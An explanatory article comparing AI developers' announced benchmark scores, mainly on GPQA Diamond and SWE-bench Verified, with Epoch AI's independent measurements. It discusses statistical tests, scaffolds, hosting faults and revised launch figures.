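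Epoch's 76% for Grok-3 mini almost certainly comes from the high effort setting, so low effort is not the reason for the difference. The model accepts only two effort settings, low and high, according to notes on Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute. Epoch tested both. On Epoch's index combining many benchmarks, the beta release scores 140 at high effort and 137 at low, according to the two *Grok-3 mini* entries, and the page with the 76% also shows 140. That page dates the model to 24 June 2025, but an Epoch data table gives 9 April, which fits a beta release better.

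The announced and measured scores for xAI's next model, Grok 4, differed by only half a point on this test.

Epoch's mathematics results can't settle the argument over the AIME chart, because Epoch used different problems. *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* describes Epoch's test as 45 mock problems written in the style of the real contest by students in an olympiad training programme. Grok 3 mini scored 78% on these and Grok 3 without reasoning scored 56%, but neither score is comparable with xAI's 82% or 77.3%. The smaller model's lead of 22 points, compared with 8 on GPQA Diamond, does suggest how much reasoning mattered for this kind of mathematics, and so how much Epoch's results for the full-size Grok 3, run without reasoning, leave out.

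## Eight developers on GPQA Diamond, and why scores differ

In September 2025 Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with those announced by eight developers, using one leading model from each. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was under three points, whereas the differences on FrontierMath were 15 points for o3 and 21 for o3-mini. The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations on GPQA Diamond, but it could easily have missed small ones.

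### The eight pairs of scores

For each developer, Epoch AI chose the best-performing model that it had also tested itself. It took most of the announced scores from the developers' papers, blog posts and model documentation. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, people with PhDs in the relevant subject score about 65% on this test, while skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access.

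| Developer | Model | Announced | Measured | Standard error | Difference | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
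| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

The last two columns come from a z-test, which expresses the gap between two scores as a number of standard errors. For Llama 4 Maverick, $z = (69.8 - 67.0)/2.8 = 1.0$. By chance alone, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur 32% of the time, so the p-value is 0.32. Epoch counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.05, which requires a z of about 1.96, or a gap of 5.5 points for this model.

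Epoch AI (2025) wrote in its newsletter that developers "accurately report" their GPQA Diamond scores for recent models. It found no evidence that they had raised these scores by voting among many answers, a method xAI used for Grok 3 on the AIME.

Two of the eight rows don't compare Epoch's score with one the developer announced for that model. Mistral had not published a GPQA result for Mistral Large, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Anthropic's row seems to contain a mix-up. The 74.9% matches the score that *Claude 4*, Anthropic's May 2025 launch post, gives for the older Opus 4 with "extended thinking", its long reasoning mode, switched off. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* reported GPQA Diamond with extended thinking on, and Willison transcribed that score as 80.9%. Epoch's 73.2% is so close to 74.9% that it probably also comes from a run without extended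 thinking. If so, the row compares two similar models in the same mode, but it doesn't check the score Anthropic announced for Opus 4.1.

### What the comparison could have missed

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a gap counted as significant in Epoch's test only if it reached about 4 points for Grok 4, and more than 6 for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. The test would miss a true exaggeration of exactly that size half the time. Smaller exaggerations can matter commercially, because the announced scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are all within two points of each other.

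Both sides used the same 198 questions, so a tester can make a more sensitive comparison by comparing the results question by question. This cancels out the part of the standard error that comes from the choice of questions. Miller calls the gain in precision from such a paired comparison "free", and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the method generally. Both works discuss comparisons between two different models. The gain should be larger still for one model tested twice, since the same questions will be hard for it both times.

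Epoch didn't calculate how pairing would affect its results, but its numbers are enough for a rough estimate for Llama 4 Maverick. One run of a model that scores 67% has a standard error of 3.3 points, while Epoch's average has one of 2.8. If Epoch used its customary 16 runs, that difference implies that chance variation in the model's answers contributes about 1.9 points to the error of a single run and 0.5 to that of the average. If Meta also averaged 16 runs, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be only about 0.7 points, and the gap of 2.8 points, the largest in the table, would be four times that. If Meta ran the test once, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the gap could well be chance. Even a gap too large to be chance would show only that the two set-ups differed, and wouldn't show that Meta had been dishonest.

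Pairing would probably help less for Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Epoch seems to have run each only once. Their standard errors match Miller's formula for a single run, and their measured scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers (145, 142 and 168 out of 198).

A full paired test would also need the developer's mark for every question. Epoch keeps these marks for its own runs, but developers often leave out much more basic information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider both reported a model's result on the same benchmark. On average, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature and the token limit, and the outsiders' reports contained 17% of them.

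The direction of the differences weakly suggests exaggeration. Six of the eight announced scores are higher than Epoch's. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, six or more would be higher about 14% of the time. Without Mistral, whose score came from a third party, six of seven are higher, and a result at least that lopsided in the developers' favor would happen about 6% of the time. But the average difference for those seven is only 1.1 points, and developers could get a gap of that size without exaggerating, because they know which settings suit their own models.

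### Beyond one test and one model each

Developers have little to gain by exaggerating their GPQA Diamond scores, because the questions are public, the test is cheap to run and many outsiders run it. Outsiders do not check most announced scores in this way. Reuel and colleagues collected data on nearly 50,000 combinations of model and benchmark, and 98% had a score from only one party. In 52% of the 181 cases where several organisations had published scores for the same model on the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5%. However, this threshold does not allow for chance, and the organisations were not always a developer and an outsider.

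A less established comparison found a larger average gap. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), by a fellow of an AI safety research programme, matched 194 announced scores on 15 benchmarks with independent ones. The announced scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6. The project took developers' scores from an aggregator website and used a language model to match model and benchmark names. Its own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models. SPAR's *How We Built This* also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which contradicts the headline result. The 5.0-point average is therefore tentative, but it is compatible with small gaps on GPQA Diamond because it covers many tests.

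Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed Epoch's test on GPQA Diamond, but one good result is weak evidence for a developer's other claims. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had raised Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

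Epoch AI compared only one recent model per developer, which left out a large gap it had already found on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic announced 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch measured 55%. This gap would have been statistically significant under the z-test that Epoch later used for the eight developers, with a p-value of about 0.001.

Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, and Anthropic's results show that settings can change a score by almost as much. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* reports that the June 2024 version of the model scored 59.4% with no worked examples and one answer per question, and 67.2% with five examples and a vote among 32 answers.

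A constant difference in settings doesn't fully explain the gaps, though. Epoch AI's score for the June version was 54%, five points below Anthropic's single-answer score, and its score for the October version was ten points below. Between the two versions, the score rose by nearly six points in Anthropic's tests but by only one in Epoch's. Anthropic may have changed its set-up in the meantime, or the newer model may have been more sensitive to the prompt. If Anthropic ran the test only once for each version, chance could also account for much of the discrepancy.

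### Prompts, scaffolds and hosting

Prompts and temperature probably affect GPQA Diamond scores less than they used to. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, scores varied about as much with the same prompt and temperature as they did when it changed both. Default temperatures in popular testing programs range from 0 to 1, and one of OpenAI's programs gives certain models their own background instructions, including a long set for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch notes that prompts had more influence on older models, which fits its explanation of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet gap.

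Scaffolds make a much larger difference on SWE-bench Verified, as the 15-point range for Kimi K2 Thinking showed. The model has to use the scaffold's tools to navigate a code repository, edit files and run commands, so a model that knows how to fix a bug but calls the tools incorrectly gets no credit. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that some models often failed this way in Epoch's runs, and that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others. DeepSeek announced a score of 57.6% for an updated version of R1 with the Agentless scaffold. The same model scored 33% with Epoch's tools.

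Leaving out problems affects scores less. OpenAI reported 69.1% for o3 on 477 of the 500 problems, or about 330 correct answers. If o3 had failed all 23 missing problems, its score on the full set would have been 66%, so the omission added at most about three points, and probably fewer. Epoch also omits 16 problems that don't run reliably on its systems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, leaving them out would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark's public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

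For models with downloadable weights, Epoch AI found that the largest source of variation was the company hosting the model. It ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs each. Some hosts rejected requests when there were too many, and others returned empty or truncated answers. Some cut off long reasoning because their token limits were lower than advertised. The setting for reasoning effort did not reach gpt-oss on Amazon's service, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Problems were worse for the recently released GLM-4.6 than for the more established Qwen3.

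### Measured scores that are too low

Nearly all of these hosting faults lower a score, so an outside tester can underestimate a model without noticing. In its experiment on hosts, Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For the Benchmarking Hub, Epoch normally removes all such errors before publishing a score, but an answer cut short by a hidden limit doesn't always produce an error message.

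Epoch's scaffold has also lowered models' scores. In September 2025, Epoch AI reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, four points higher than Sonnet 4's. That puts Sonnet 4 at about 61%, whereas Anthropic had announced 72.7%. When Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the scores of the models it retested rose significantly, so Epoch's earlier setup probably caused some of the gap.

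The API used to test a model can also affect its score. OpenAI has reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses API instead of the older Chat Completions API. According to its FAQ, Epoch uses Chat Completions for OpenAI's models. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between two such APIs on tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service.

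Epoch AI writes that testers of open models have to experiment a lot, trying to reproduce known scores through outside hosts. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes the measured score less independent of the announced one, because a tester who keeps looking for faults while the score is too low and stops when it matches will tend to confirm the announced score. Half of the models in the eight-developer comparison have downloadable weights, so some of the close agreement could have arisen this way, though there is no evidence that it did.

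### The GPT-6 Astra launch figures

Announced scores can also change after publication. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in a blog post on 3 September 2026, withdrew the post soon after publishing it, and put it back later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini compared archived copies and found that some figures had changed again by the next day:

| Test | Model | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
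|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath grew from about 10 points to 20 and then settled at about 15, although Astra's score never changed. Only about 41 problems count towards the score on the corrected Tier 4, so a 10-point fall is a difference of about four problems.

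Other changes went against OpenAI's interest. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, two Anthropic models each gained between one and two points. On a cybersecurity test, OpenAI raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. It then considered reversing the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

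OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, scaffold and run. It said its changes were meant to give the best estimate of the performance available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, didn't find late changes surprising but wanted companies to state what had changed in the test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford pointed out that a company can rerun tests quickly and that higher scores are "better for their marketing". They also criticised the technical document published with Astra for omitting even the number of questions in the hallucination test.

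The largest difference came from the scaffold. OpenAI reported in its post that Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. ARC Prize measured 99.9% with a powerful scaffold and 63% with its standard one.
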